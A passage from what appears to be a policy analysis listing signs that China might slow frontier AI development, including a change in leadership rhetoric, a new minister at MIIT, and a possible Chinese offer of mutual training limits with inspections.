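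- **A change of words about speed.** Xi or the Politburo says that some AI research should slow down, or tells officials which of development and security comes first when they conflict.

- **A new approach at MIIT.** The legislature removed Li Lecheng as industry minister on 6 November, Xinhua reported, without giving a reason. A new minister can more easily abandon a predecessor's targets, as the railways showed in 2011. The change means little unless the ministry's policy on frontier models also changes.

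- **A Chinese offer.** Beijing proposes equal limits on training and says what inspectors could see. This would be the clearest sign that it had objected to the American terms and was willing to slow down on others.
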